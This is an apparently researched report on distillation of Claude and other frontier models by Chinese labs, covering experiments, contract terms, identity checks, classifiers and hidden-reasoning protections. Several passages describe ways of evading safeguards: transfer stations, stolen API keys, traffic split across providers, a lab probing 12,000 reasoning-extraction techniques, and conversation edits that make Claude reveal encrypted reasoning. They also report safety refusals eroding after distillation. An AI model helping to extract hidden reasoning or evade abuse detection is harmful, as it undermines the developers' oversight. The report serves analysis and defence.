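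The pattern can survive training. A model that learns to imitate watermarked answers also picks up a faint version of their preference for green, especially if the sorting depends on only a few preceding tokens, so that the same combinations keep recurring. Suppose that 51 percent of the new model's tokens are green:

- **In 1,000 tokens**, the examiner would expect 510 green ones instead of 500. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16, so a difference of 10 could easily be chance.
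- **In 100,000 tokens**, the examiner would expect 51,000 instead of 50,000. The standard deviation is now about 158, so the difference is more than six standard deviations and almost certainly isn't chance.

The calculation treats each token as a separate coin toss, so the examiner must leave out repeated phrases. An examiner can cheaply generate 100,000 tokens from an open-weight model, so a watermark could expose distillation even if a developer had mixed the answers with a lot of other data, unless this made the preference too faint to measure.

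Bessent presented no such result. In the remarks MeriTalk quotes, he didn't name a Chinese model, the American lab whose watermark it carried, or the people who tested it. He may have used "watermarks" loosely for traces such as K3 calling itself Claude. He also said Chinese companies try to reconstruct American models' "code", which isn't what distillation does.

The researchers in Shen's article, published two days later, complained that officials had given no evidence for the White House's broader charge against Moonshot, and some called the charge "political" or "reckless". Greenblatt's finding comes closest to independent support for Bessent, because it suggests that K3 carries traces of an American model. But it concerns only one Chinese model, and Colville doesn't mention a watermark.

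Public outputs would also complicate a real watermark test. If Claude's answers carried a watermark, copies on websites and in downloadable datasets would carry it too, and a developer that had never used Claude could pick up the watermark by training on them. A lab could largely solve this by using a separate watermark key for accounts it suspected of distillation. Only answers sent to those accounts would carry that key's pattern, so finding it in a Chinese model would strongly suggest that the developer had used the accounts or obtained answers from someone who had. The lab could give the key to an independent examiner, who could test any open-weight model without revealing to distillers what to look for.

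## Experiments on how much a model gains from another model's outputs

Traces of Claude in a Chinese model suggest that the developer trained on Claude's answers, but they don't show how much better the model became. Experimenters can measure this for smaller models by training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher) and comparing the student's test scores before and after. The results range from very large gains to losses, and depend heavily on what the student could already do.

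### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. In classic distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use a standard version, in which training reduces this quantity:

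L = Σ p(y) × [ln p(y) − ln q(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability that the teacher gives to an output y, q(y) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible output. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose both models have to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" (the numbers are invented):

| Next word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.80 | 0.50 |
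| Sydney | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The loss is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.50) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10), or about 0.19. Training changes the student's parameters to reduce this loss, so the student learns the right answer and also how much probability the teacher gives each wrong one.

A company that owns both models can train one on the full list of probabilities the other gives for each next token. Google, for example, used a form of knowledge distillation to refine its Gemma 3 models, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). Outsiders normally can't do this, because an API doesn't supply the full list. Different model families also divide text into tokens differently, so their lists wouldn't line up.

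An outsider can still collect the teacher's answers and train the student to find them likely. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, write the objective as:

L = −Σ ln q(reasoning, answer | question)

The sum now covers the collected examples. If the teacher answers "Canberra" and the student gave that word a probability of 0.50, the student's loss is −ln 0.50, or 0.69. If training raises that probability to 0.70, the loss falls to 0.36. For a longer answer, the loss is the sum over all tokens, so training on one page of reasoning makes hundreds of small corrections to the student.

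With enough samples, both methods train the student toward the same probabilities. In 100 replies, the teacher would say "Canberra" about 80 times and "Sydney" about 15, so the outsider would slowly learn what the probabilities show at once. But the outsider can also discard bad answers. Kajitsuka and colleagues keep only answers that match a known solution. A student that never sees "Sydney" could learn to give the right answer more often than its teacher.

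### Writing tasks, cleaning data and grading answers

A developer can also have a stronger model invent training tasks for the student. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert writes that finding good tasks is now often harder than getting answers to them. A strong model can also clean a dataset by removing duplicates and junk or spotting small reasoning errors.

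A stronger model can also train a student model by grading its answers instead of supplying answers to imitate. Suppose the student makes four attempts at a task and the stronger model scores them 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. The average is 0.5, so reinforcement learning makes the second attempt more likely and the first and third less likely. The student never trains on text the grader wrote, so a comparison of the two models' answers might find no trace of the grader.

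CNAS points out that it takes a capable grader to judge whether a whole codebase still works after translation into another programming language, though not to check a simple sum. Lambert doubts that Chinese labs gain much from this kind of grading, because it is unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to use for it.

*Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (2025) provides some experimental support for combining imitation with rewards. It compares the combination with imitation alone, using Llama 3 models. With a 3-billion-parameter student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher, adding rewards raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 1.9 percentage points. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the gain was 3.27 points. These gains are useful, but the students were very small by current standards.

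### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early imitators mostly collected final answers. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's replies. The models learned to sound like ChatGPT, and people who compared their replies with ChatGPT's often liked them about as much. But tests of factual knowledge, coding and reasoning showed little improvement except on tasks that the training data covered well.

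The results looked very different two years later, when experimenters had reasoning traces to train on. The s1 project trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 examples, with traces from Google's Gemini, and greatly improved its competition mathematics. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil its R1 model into smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives these scores for R1 and four students based on Qwen2.5:

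| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(R1 has far more parameters in total than it uses for any one token, so the largest student is much smaller than the table suggests.)

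Even the smallest student did well on MATH, a set of competition problems mostly easier than AIME's. On GPQA, it scored not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The examples totaled about 4 billion tokens, a small fraction of what Lambert thinks MiniMax collected from Claude.

Epoch AI says in a footnote that DeepSeek trained these students on R1's token probabilities. Hugging Face describes the training as plain fine-tuning on R1's text, which fits the 800,000 written examples better. If Hugging Face is right, any outsider who obtained the same text could have done the same.

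Epoch AI also estimated how much pre-training compute a developer would otherwise have needed to reach the students' scores. The estimated saving was several-fold for GPQA and several orders of magnitude for MATH. Epoch AI is wary of these figures because they differ so much, and it looked for evidence on a wider range of skills. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it can account for at most that saving. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably much smaller than GPT-5, but it lost to GPT-5 in only 56 percent of head-to-head votes. However, small models do noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

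From this evidence, Epoch AI "weakly" guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad set of skills several-fold, but less than tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A threefold saving would be a large benefit, but a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would still perform as if it had just under a third.

### Why some students gain little or get worse

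Many student models already have most of the abilities that training on a teacher model's answers could give them. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on other models' solutions to mathematics problems. They then compared the students with the same models before distillation, which earlier researchers had not done. Most performed worse after distillation. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that the students forgot some of what they had learned in pre-training.

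They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers scored over 30 points higher than the students. Distillation now helped in most cases. When they compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one, distillation consistently improved the students on 11 of the 15 tasks. The better teacher helped mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more usable examples. On the same problems, its reasoning wasn't much better to learn from. This supports Lambert's view that distillation helps most when a lab moves into an area where its own training is weak.

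An experiment by Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, used recent American models as teachers. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model:

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
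| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The student's GSM8K score started near zero, which suggests that it hadn't learned to present its answers in the form the test required. Some of its large gain may come from learning that form. On the harder MATH problems, the traces added only 1 to 5 points to what the student got from questions and answers alone.

In a separate experiment with an ordinary, undefended teacher, the same student reached 58 percent on GSM8K after faulty traces were filtered out. The teacher in the main experiments was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which anyone can download. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, but a developer teaching school mathematics to a small model may not need Claude. Lambert says that in larger projects, too, the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model. However, an easy mathematics test can't show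 whether an open model would teach long coding tasks as well as Claude.

A student model also needs enough capacity to learn from its teacher's outputs. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer didn't consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or larger teachers. They did better with a mixture of long and short examples. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a system that called a model several times for each problem. Changing the data or the length of training never brought a 1.7-billion-parameter student up to the teacher's level, but a 4-billion-parameter student outperformed it.

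*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, based on a simplified model that sorts items into two classes. For the student to improve, the training data has to reveal something the teacher knows and the student doesn't, and the student has to be able to represent it. If the student can't represent it, better data won't help. Frontier Chinese models are much larger than these students, so capacity is probably less of a problem for them. They are also more likely to know the material already.

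### What hidden reasoning is worth

Final answers alone can teach a student model very little. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) trained a Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, with the reasoning left out. The student's GSM8K score rose from 67.25 to 68.68 percent. Its score on 500 harder problems rose from 32.6 to 34 percent, a gain of seven correct answers that could easily be chance. The s1 project also used about 1,000 examples, but they included reasoning and its student was about 20 times larger.

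Allouah and colleagues found that summaries taught their student model less than full traces did but still led to real improvement, and that bare answers were generally the least useful. Lambert thinks data collected without reasoning would be very hard to train on.

A student model can learn less from shortened reasoning, even when that reasoning is correct. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers with almost identical accuracy (58.98 and 58.92 percent), one of which had learned to reason briefly. The student of the brief teacher scored 56.88 percent, and the other student scored 58.96 percent. The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, so an API customer couldn't copy it directly. But the result suggests that a student needs to see steps that a stronger model can skip.

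*ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models copied how their teachers move between possible solutions, including the bad habit of continuing to think after finding the answer. Each solution they tried was less likely to be right than one from the original model, but they tried more solutions and scored higher.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems itself and learns from whether it succeeded. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with distillation by training several open models on the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy in all but one case. The paper also tests distillation followed by reinforcement learning on models of up to 3 billion parameters, where the combination beat either method alone.

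A calculation with invented numbers shows why distillation followed by reinforcement learning could work. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 20,000 attempts. If it makes 64 attempts during training, it will almost certainly fail every time, so reinforcement learning has no success to reward. If distillation raises the rate to one in 20, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 percent. Reinforcement learning can then make success routine. Javaheri and colleagues found the same pattern, with distillation doing more to raise the chance that a model would solve a problem given many attempts, and reinforcement learning doing more to make its first attempt correct.

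Other researchers disagree about which method is better on its own. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) cites evidence that distillation is cheaper and more effective for small models. The choice of teacher may explain some of the disagreement, because most of the students Javaheri and colleagues trained had a 14-billion-parameter teacher, which is far weaker than Claude. They also gave both methods the same questions but not the same computing budget, and reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each question.

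The gain also depends on how a developer uses the teacher. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests long tasks in which a student can consult a stronger model but sees only its text. Students that imitated the adviser's responses reached 55.4, while students trained by using the advice to score their own attempts reached 59.8. Students that learned from their own successes without an adviser reached 52.1. The outside model therefore added 7.7 points under the best method and 3.3 points under simple imitation.

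A model can sometimes prepare for reinforcement learning without a stronger teacher. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), a model that first trained on its own solutions did at least as well on mathematics as one that first trained on traces from QwQ-32B, a strong open reasoning model. Its solutions were more diverse than the traces, and the model trained on the traces became wordier and more repetitive.

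These results suggest that distillation plays a modest part in the best Chinese models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls data from frontier models a "fantastic" way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert likewise thinks distillation contributes a smaller share of final performance as labs have expanded reinforcement learning. Neither measures its effect on a particular Chinese model. Distillation could still greatly help a lab short of computing power, because a model with a good start would waste fewer attempts on problems it cannot solve.

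### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student model can outscore its teacher on some tests. The 3-billion-parameter student that received both answers and rewards from an 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 83.02 percent on GSM8K, against the teacher's 80.97. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the two effectively tied, with the student at 40.02 percent and the teacher at 39.88.

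*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that weaker teacher models can improve stronger students during pre-training, and that making the teacher stronger sometimes makes the student worse. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students larger than their teachers outperformed them only when distillation data was limited. With enough data, they ended up at the teacher's level. To get past that level, a developer has to add something the teacher didn't provide, such as a filter that removes the teacher's mistakes or reinforcement learning on new problems.

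Commercial models have surpassed the models they were distilled from. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one time better than the larger Opus, and Lambert, writing in Interconnects, attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus. A Chinese lab that trains on Claude's answers could therefore surpass Claude in principle, but it would need good training methods of its own.

Whether distillation is worthwhile also depends on whether the developer has to train the teacher. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws*, distillation beats ordinary training when a teacher already exists, up to an amount of compute that grows with the size of the student. If the developer has to train the teacher as well, and wants only one student, ordinary training is usually better. A lab that distils Claude is in the first situation, because Anthropic has already paid to train the teacher.

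### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic and OpenAI warn that a distilled model may have the original's skills without its safeguards. Jahan and Sun (2025) tested this in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They trained a Llama 3 model on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, and then sent it 50 dangerous medical requests. It gave unsafe responses to 86 percent of them, compared with 46 percent before training.

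The student had therefore lost some of its own caution and had not acquired the teacher's. But the teacher failed on 66 percent of the requests, so this was a poor test of what happens when the teacher is well protected.

Budathoki and colleagues trained three small models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests, using larger models from the same families as teachers and harmless instructions as data. They also fine-tuned the same models on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher. For each student, the table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where distillation did the most damage:

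| Student | Test | Before | After distillation | After fine-tuning without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | HarmBench | 12.18% | 39.75% | 22.50% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 51.36% | 53.18% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | HarmBench | 17.69% | 30.81% | 31.94% |

For Gemma and Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly more damage than distillation, so much of the loss may come from further training of any kind rather than from copying another model. When the researchers removed the markers in the examples that separate the user's words from the model's, the students mostly kept more of their caution but learned less.

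Other results are mixed. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models produced stereotypes in response to 10.5 percent of ordinary prompts, compared with 4.91 percent for similar instruction-tuned models. But in one test designed to extract private information, the distilled models leaked it 49.7 percent of the time, compared with 96.53 percent for the instruction-tuned models. *DART* (2026) describes a student model that learned its teacher's reasoning without the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that a gap between teacher and student remains even when developers try to distil safe behaviour, and that a larger teacher doesn't reliably close it.

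A student model can also pick up some of its teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work on this effect. The original researchers saw it when the teacher and student started from the same base model, so it may not apply to a Chinese model trained on Claude's outputs.

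The labs are right that developers can't count on safeguards to carry over from teacher to student. But a developer can give the student safety training afterwards, and these experiments don't show how dangerous a finished commercial model would be. They also used harmless training data, so they don't show whether a student gains dangerous skills from a teacher that refuses to demonstrate them.

### Why no experiment settles the real case

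All these student models are far smaller than the models in dispute. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 90 times as many as the largest student described here. Outsiders still cannot run the direct test, which would compare two large training runs that differ only in the disputed data, and the test is getting more expensive. CNAS cites a projection by Epoch AI that training runs of this kind will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

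A result could also go out of date quickly. CNAS notes that using an American model to grade problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve probably has a different effect from using it to grade problems that take 10 million. An experiment on mathematics traces provides little evidence about either effect.

It is also unclear what the run without the disputed data should contain. If the developer removed Claude's answers without replacing them, the difference between the two runs might be large. In practice, it would probably replace them with its own model's solutions, answers from an open model or data bought from a supplier, and the difference would then be smaller. The second comparison better indicates what the developer would lose if Anthropic cut off its access completely.

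A cheaper experiment would start from one pre-trained model and repeat only the post-training, where distillation probably matters most. Developers with the data could run it, and they probably make similar small comparisons whenever they choose what to train on. But a company accused of taking the data has little reason to publish the results.

Without such a test, people look for signs of distillation in the models' uneven scores. CNAS points out that Chinese models lag further behind on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI than on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. CNAS acknowledges that a focus on commercially useful skills could also explain this difference.

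Lambert suggests another explanation, that Chinese labs approach benchmarks in a different way that makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* gives some reason to take this seriously. Across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed closed ones by about four to six months when the questions were public, and by eight to ten months when they were private. This comparison covers open models in general, not just Chinese ones. A developer can tune its model to public questions, or train on data that happens to contain them, without copying anyone's model.

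A developer might also combine distillation with tuning for benchmarks by asking Claude thousands of questions that resemble a public test. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be especially likely to do well on chosen tests and worse elsewhere. A gap between public and private scores therefore can't show whether a developer used Claude, but it suggests that public scores exaggerate how much the developer gained.

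## Contract terms, account checks and product changes used against the trade

A lab may want to stop a rival from collecting its models' answers even if it doesn't know how much the rival gains from them. The oldest defences are contract terms and account checks, which depend on the lab finding out who its customers are. Since the end of August 2026, Anthropic has also restricted what customers can do with Claude's hidden reasoning, which hinders even distillers it hasn't identified.

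### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let customers build products on Claude and offer them to their own customers, but customers may not "train competing AI models or resell the Services except as expressly approved by Anthropic". They must also keep to Anthropic's list of supported regions and help the company verify who they are and how they use Claude. The rules on regions and competing models predate the current dispute, since Anthropic (2024) included both in its March 2024 terms for Claude on Google Cloud. OpenAI similarly has its own list of supported countries and a general ban on using its models' outputs to build competitors.

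A transfer station breaks Anthropic's terms by reselling access, and a developer with an account breaks them by training a rival model on Claude's answers. The terms also forbid customers to help anyone else train a competing model, so a customer who sells logs for that purpose has broken them too. It is harder to enforce the terms against a developer that buys the logs, because it may never have agreed to them.

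The contract also looks weak for recovering money. It rules out claims for lost profits and caps most liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a company paid $1 million for Claude and used it to build a rival worth billions, Anthropic could apparently claim no more than $1 million for the breach, although the cap might not protect a customer who had committed fraud. The terms are more useful for cutting a customer off. Anthropic may suspend access once it "reasonably believes" that a customer has broken the rules on regions, resale or competing models, without first proving a breach to an arbitrator.

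### The ownership rule

Until September 2025, Chinese companies could lawfully get Claude through subsidiaries outside China. Anthropic then barred companies that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, which cited the Financial Times. It also covers customers who get Claude through another company's cloud platform, Outlook Business reported in *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

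Anthropic bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, and gives ownership of more than 50 percent as one example. The rule might therefore also cover an organisation in which a Chinese company holds 40 percent of the shares and can appoint the board.

Chains of ownership are less clear. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Tokyo. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Beijing company 36 percent of the Tokyo firm, which is below the threshold. But the Beijing company controls the holding company, which controls the Tokyo firm. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how to count indirect stakes, though its concern with control suggests that it would bar the Tokyo firm.

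CNA reported that Nicholas Cook, the lawyer who called the rule the first of its kind, expected it to have a modest immediate commercial effect because many of the companies concerned had already chosen Chinese models. The rule didn't stop Alibaba, to which Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts the following summer. It works against companies that buy under their own names, and it may have pushed some of them towards resellers, though the resale trade already existed.

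The rule applies regardless of what a customer does, so it also shuts out legitimate users. A Chinese-owned shipping firm in Singapore that uses Claude to translate invoices would lose access, just as an AI developer would. When reporters asked about the rule, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he wasn't familiar with the case but that China opposed the "politicisation" of technology and trade.

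### Registration and payment

According to Qian, a new customer must first supply a foreign phone number, an overseas payment card and a matching billing address. In February 2026 Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

These checks deter casual users and take most honest customers a few minutes. They do much less against a transfer station, because its suppliers sell phone numbers and cards in bulk. They also can't detect a stolen account, because its real owner has already passed every check. Anthropic reports that proxy services often use API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach a model, taken from legitimate companies. In a separate hacking case, an intruder kept using one company's stolen AI key for roughly three weeks.

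Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for all activity and fees on their accounts. A small company whose API key leaks could therefore have to pay for a stranger's distillation, unless Anthropic waived the charges.

### Photo identification

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian describes Claude as the first major consumer AI service to check identity this closely. Certain uses of Claude or signs of abuse trigger the request, so many customers never see it. Qian's connection through Singapore didn't trigger it.

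The black-market price of Worldcoin iris scans gives a rough idea of what a wider check would cost sellers. Suppose a verified identity for Claude also costs $30, and a station sells tokens on the same terms as in the earlier $100 example, which left it about 11 cents per dollar of list-price use:

| Source of the tokens | Without an identity check | With a $30 identity |
|---|---|---|
| $5 free credit | Brings in 57 cents, so the account must cost less than that | Loses at least $29.43 |
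| $200 monthly subscription | Needs $1,750 of list-price use to break even | Needs about $2,010 |

Checking every user's identity would end the farming of free credits but add only 15 percent to the cost of a shared subscription. It would also require honest users to submit a passport or driving licence.

Qian's main objection is that such checks create business for people who sell false identities. She compares the checks to China's internet controls, which made selling virtual private networks a thriving trade. Sellers can recruit real people to pass the checks, or use AI to forge documents and deepfake selfies.

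This harm is serious, but the checks still deter some resale. A seller who has to pay for the use of someone's face for each account must charge more, and some buyers will give up. Qian doesn't estimate how many identities people have bought for Claude in particular. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges ask for similar proof, so the market in identities would exist without Anthropic, though Anthropic's checks probably add to it. Asking for documents only when other evidence looks suspicious limits both the harm and the burden on users.

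### Classifiers and links between accounts

Once an account is open, the lab can examine what it sends. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort traffic by how much it resembles distillation. Some of them check for attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also compares behaviour across accounts. Qian describes Clio, an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across many conversations and once exposed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to generate search-engine spam.

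A lab that reviews one exchange at a time can miss a lot of misuse. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. The studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed that the apps presented these characters to users as human. Distillers' requests for data analysis or code can look just as innocent.

A classifier with a low error rate can still flag many innocent customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose a lab has a million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers, and its classifier flags 90 percent of the distillers and 1 percent of everyone else (these numbers are invented). It would flag 4,500 distillers and 9,950 other accounts, so more than two-thirds of the flagged customers would be innocent.

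Links between accounts can greatly improve on this. Suppose the lab acts only if a flagged account also shares a payment method and coordinated timing with many others, and that this is true of 80 percent of the flagged distillers but only 1 percent of the flagged innocent customers. It would then act against 3,600 distillers and about 100 innocent customers, but it would miss 1,400 distillers, compared with 500 before. The innocent customers affected would tend to be those who share infrastructure for good reasons, such as the staff of a university.

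Distillers can test a lab's defences too. According to Anthropic, one lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. Claude's defences rejected the vast majority, but the lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. A distiller may need only one reliable technique, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that a lab's defences are adequate.

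### Bans

Banning an account seldom cuts off a transfer station's customers. Alibaba, for example, quickly switched to a second pool of accounts. Bans still cost the suppliers money, because they lose whatever remains on each banned account and have to replace the account.

Innocent users can lose their accounts too. People in China who lose theirs are breaking the regional rules, but a detection system may confuse them with travellers or emigrants who have foreign cards.

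The regional rules let Anthropic act when a customer's requests alone would not justify it. In May 2026 it banned researchers on two state-supported projects involving toxins, citing evasion of those rules. Its biological classifier had allowed most of the work by design, because the same research could produce either medicines or poisons.

### Who can see the warning signs

CNAS sorts the evidence available to detectors into four kinds:

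- **Prompt signals** show what the customer asks for and what the model returns.
- **Identity signals** include the account's name, age, API key and payment method.
- **Network signals** show where a request comes from and whether it passed through a service that hides its origin.
- **Behavioural signals** include the volume of requests, repeated templates across accounts and a sudden move to a new model.

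A lab sees nearly all of this when a customer uses its own API honestly. Each kind of intermediary removes a different part:

| Customer's route | What the lab sees | What the intermediary sees |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform, such as Amazon's | Perhaps little or nothing | Nearly everything, for the models it hosts |
| Routing service, such as OpenRouter | Prompts, possibly under the service's own credentials and network address | The customer's account, and how it divides requests among models |
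| Transfer station | Prompts, under a purchased identity and a disguised address, mixed with other people's traffic | In principle, the prompts and who sent them |

(The routing and transfer station rows assume that the requests then go to the lab's own API. If they go to a cloud platform, the platform sees what the lab would have seen.)

Blocking a transfer station's network addresses doesn't help much, because stations rent the same servers as ordinary businesses and change them faster than labs can update their blocklists. But a station can't hide the prompts, since the model has to process them. Prompt signals are therefore the hardest for a distiller to suppress and the most damaging for a lab to lose.

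Cloud platforms' privacy promises limit labs' view of how their models are used. Amazon promises not to share inputs or outputs with model makers, so a hospital or bank can use Claude without showing its records to Anthropic. The same promise keeps Anthropic from seeing the records of a distiller that gets through Amazon's checks. Amazon could look for the distiller itself, but CNAS points out that privacy commitments may also limit what a platform does with its own data, and that the platform's contracts may not make clear whether it or the lab is responsible.

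Cloud platforms also have less to lose. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer models from Chinese labs that Anthropic accuses of distillation, and can earn money whichever model customers use. Google has more reason to care because it also makes Gemini. Routing services make more money when they handle more requests. OpenRouter has a setting that restricts requests to models whose makers allow distillation, but customers have to switch it on, so it won't stop a determined distiller.

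A developer can avoid the routing company by running free software such as LiteLLM on its own server. The developer then holds the only record of how it divided its requests. If it splits them evenly among OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, each company sees only a third of the campaign.

Even on its own API, a lab may be unable to review past requests, because some customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't keep their requests. Anthropic lists abuse of this arrangement among the ways that state-linked researchers evade its controls, and argues that keeping data is necessary to identify misuse. Keeping it would make detection easier, but customers who chose zero data retention to protect their own secrets would lose that protection.

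### Hiding the reasoning

Labs can also make answers less useful to whoever collects them. The first major step was to stop showing the model's full reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

The full version of Claude's reasoning still leaves Anthropic's servers, but in encrypted form. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that the customer's software can send it back with a later request, and that Anthropic can then check that Claude produced it. Claude can then continue its earlier reasoning during a long task without the customer being able to read it.

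A model's reasoning is hard to hide because, as the programmer Armin Ronacher writes, reasoning traces "really are just text". The model writes its reasoning before its answer, and in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, special markers separate the two so that software can send them to different places. Ronacher presumes that closed models work similarly. A closed model can therefore still repeat its reasoning in the visible answer if someone finds a way to make it, as Anthropic says several Chinese labs did.

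The experiments on small student models suggest that the step was worthwhile but incomplete, because the models still learned something from summaries. But honest developers lost a way to find out why Claude had made a mistake.

### Preserved thinking

Anthropic's autumn changes protect the encrypted reasoning that customers send back to its API. According to *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help page, distillers had found they could make Claude reveal this reasoning by changing the conversation around it. The API now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before each piece of reasoning have not changed since Claude produced it. If they have, the API returns an error or, if the customer has chosen this option, removes the reasoning and lets Claude answer without it.

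On some models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can now use it. Coverage varies by model:

| Models | Accounts subject to the conversation check | Reasoning tied to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Those created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | Those created since 31 August 2026 | Not listed |

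Anthropic also restricts moving reasoning from a more advanced model to a less capable one with weaker safeguards. Without this restriction, a distiller could generate reasoning with the most advanced model and then try to extract it through the model with the weakest safeguards.

Unlike a ban, these checks don't require Anthropic to know who the customer is. They also apply to Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, where Anthropic may see little of the traffic.

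Tying reasoning to an account could hurt the wider resale trade as well. A transfer station that moves a customer to another account mid-task would lose Claude's earlier reasoning, and Anthropic warns that the next response may be slower and use more tokens. The station could keep each customer on one account, but then a ban would interrupt the customer's work. Neither problem affects someone who buys logs only for the visible answers.

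The exemption for older accounts lets anyone with an account opened before 31 August use Opus 5.5 without the check. Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there, but the campaigns it disclosed in September targeted its Opus models, so older accounts have become more valuable to distillers. Product changes don't require anyone to show a passport, so they should create less demand for false identities than photo checks do, but this exemption may encourage people to steal or sell established accounts.

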